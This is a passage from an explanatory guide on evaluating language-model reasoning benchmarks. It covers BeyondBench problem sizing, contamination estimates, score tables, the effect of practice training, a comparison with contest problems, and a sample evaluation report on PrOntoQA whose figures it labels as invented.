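The software also makes a problem smaller if its answer might not fit within the model's output limit, so that a cut-off answer isn't counted as bad reasoning. Moving a tower of *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves at about 12 tokens each, or about 3,060 tokens for eight discs and 12,276 for ten. An evaluator who compares models with different output limits should check that they received problems of the same size.

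#### How fresh the problems are

Srivastava and colleagues calculate that a training set of a trillion examples would have less than one chance in a thousand of containing a given test problem, based on more than 10¹⁵ possible instances per task. Their formula counts combinations of settings and seeds, but different seeds can produce the same problem. For example, an empty 4 × 4 board is the same queens puzzle whatever the seed. For Boolean satisfiability, one of the hard tasks, they claim a lower figure of more than 10¹² instances, and with that number the formula gives no useful guarantee.

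The published evaluation also uses a fixed seed, 42, and the code is public, so an evaluator should choose a new seed and keep it private until the test is over.

#### Scores and the effect of practice

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. They also trained five of them on 66,000 problems from the generator, made with a different seed from the test problems. The table includes the results for one of the five, Qwen2.5-7B.

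| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tools | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after practice | 89.2% | 68.4% | 28.6% | 57.4% |

GPT-5 leads the published ranking only because it could use tools such as a code interpreter. Without tools, it scored lower than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company. The higher score measures the model and its tools together, as did the bAbI score of GPT-3 with a logic solver.

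Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score by 21 points and put it ahead of a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. The first fifth of the training data produced more than half of the gain. The three scores in the last row average 62.1%, not 57.4%, so at least one published figure must be wrong, but the gain is large either way.

Srivastava and colleagues consider this evidence that the benchmark resists cheating. They argue that if a model learns general methods from similar problems, it has learned to reason about them, and that the test should measure this ability. Their comparison with fixed tests supports part of the argument, since the same model reached 97.8% on MATH after training on the test questions. But an evaluator who doesn't know which models have practised could still mistake practice for general ability.

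The hard tasks improved less, by 12 points. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being NP-complete, which means that no known method solves them efficiently as they grow. That explanation is weak for problems this small. The satisfiability problems have at most eight variables, so there are at most 256 combinations to try. Some of the other hard tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, aren't NP-complete. Longer training or a stronger model might well raise these scores.

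Scores for newer models are hard to find. Ecosyste.ms' 2026 copy of the *BeyondBench* README lists five models, with GPT-5 still at the top and none newer. The software had by then grown to 79 tasks, so scores from the current version may not be comparable with the published ones. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), another test with checkable puzzles, includes somewhat later models. Its best result was 56.0%, which GPT-5.2 reached with one of the two strategies tested; with the other, it solved 27.0%. Stronger models have appeared since then too.

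### Comparing it with new contest problems

An evaluator could use problems that experts have just written instead of a generator. The AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, has 30 problems a year. They are new to every model on the day of the contest, but the answers soon appear online. Srivastava and colleagues found that web search raised GPT-5's score on the 2025 problems from 68.4% to 85.7%. Web search added between half a point and one and a half points on BeyondBench's hard tasks, depending on which of their tables one uses.

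| | Repaired PrOntoQA | BeyondBench | New contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of new items | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | High, because experts write each one |
| Control of difficulty | Good, through hops and dead ends | Good, through the size of each puzzle | Little |
| Realism | Low, with invented categories and simple sentences | Low, with puzzles that ordinary software can solve | Higher, though the problems are still tidy and complete |
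| Resistance to training | Weak | Strong against recall, weak against practice | Strong against recall until publication, weak against practice on older contests |

Thirty problems also give an imprecise score. At 70%, the margin of error is about 16 points, so one year's contest can distinguish only models whose scores are far apart. BeyondBench is better for finding the problem size at which a model starts to fail, while contest problems are better for testing whether it can find an unfamiliar argument. Neither directly replaces PrOntoQA as a test of deduction from a passage, but NoRA and similar relational benchmarks come closer.

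Evaluators should be cautious about using any replacement's scores to predict accuracy elsewhere. Bommarito compared SHELF's machine-written documents with human-written passages and library records. The models ranked in a similar order on all of them, but their scores did not carry over. A generated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models without showing how often either will be right in practice.

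### A completed report on a 99% score

Suppose a developer says that a new model "can reason logically" because it scores 99% on five-hop PrOntoQA. An evaluator's report might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Protocol | 400 items with invented categories and statements in reverse order. Eight solved examples in the prompt, written reasoning, one attempt, no tools. The model got 396 right (95% interval: 97.5% to 99.6%). |
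| Ceiling | A program confirmed all 400 stored answers, so the ceiling is 100%. Four rival models score at least 98%, so the test can't rank them. |
| Known exposure | The developer trained the model on 50,000 items from the public generator, with up to five hops. It has not disclosed the seeds, so the test items may be among them. |
| Partial-input baseline | A small model trained on 10,000 altered items scores 51% from the question alone and 52% from the passage alone. With the full item, following the most-mentioned category gives the right answer 97% of the time. |
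| Altered items | 98.5% with a new seed and 98% with new category names, but 81% when the most-mentioned category leads to a dead end. A rival that has not trained on PrOntoQA scores 98% on ordinary items and 97% on the dead-end ones. |
| Proof score | 93% of proofs are sound on the original items and 66% on the dead-end items. The grader allows one skipped step at a time and rejects any proof that relies on an invented rule. |
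| Control benchmark | 71% on 200 problems from FOLIO, compared with 70% for the same model before its PrOntoQA training. The difference is well within the margin of error. |

The model gave unsound proofs for 28 of the original items but answered 24 of those correctly. Guessing would have got about 14 right, so it probably had another way to find the answer. The drop to 81% suggests that counting mentions was part of it, and the rival's steady score makes it unlikely that the dead-end items are simply harder. The evidence supports this sentence:

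After training on items from the same generator, the model answers nearly all ordinary five-hop PrOntoQA questions correctly, but it appears to rely partly on a counting shortcut. There is no sign that this training improved its reasoning on logic problems written by people.
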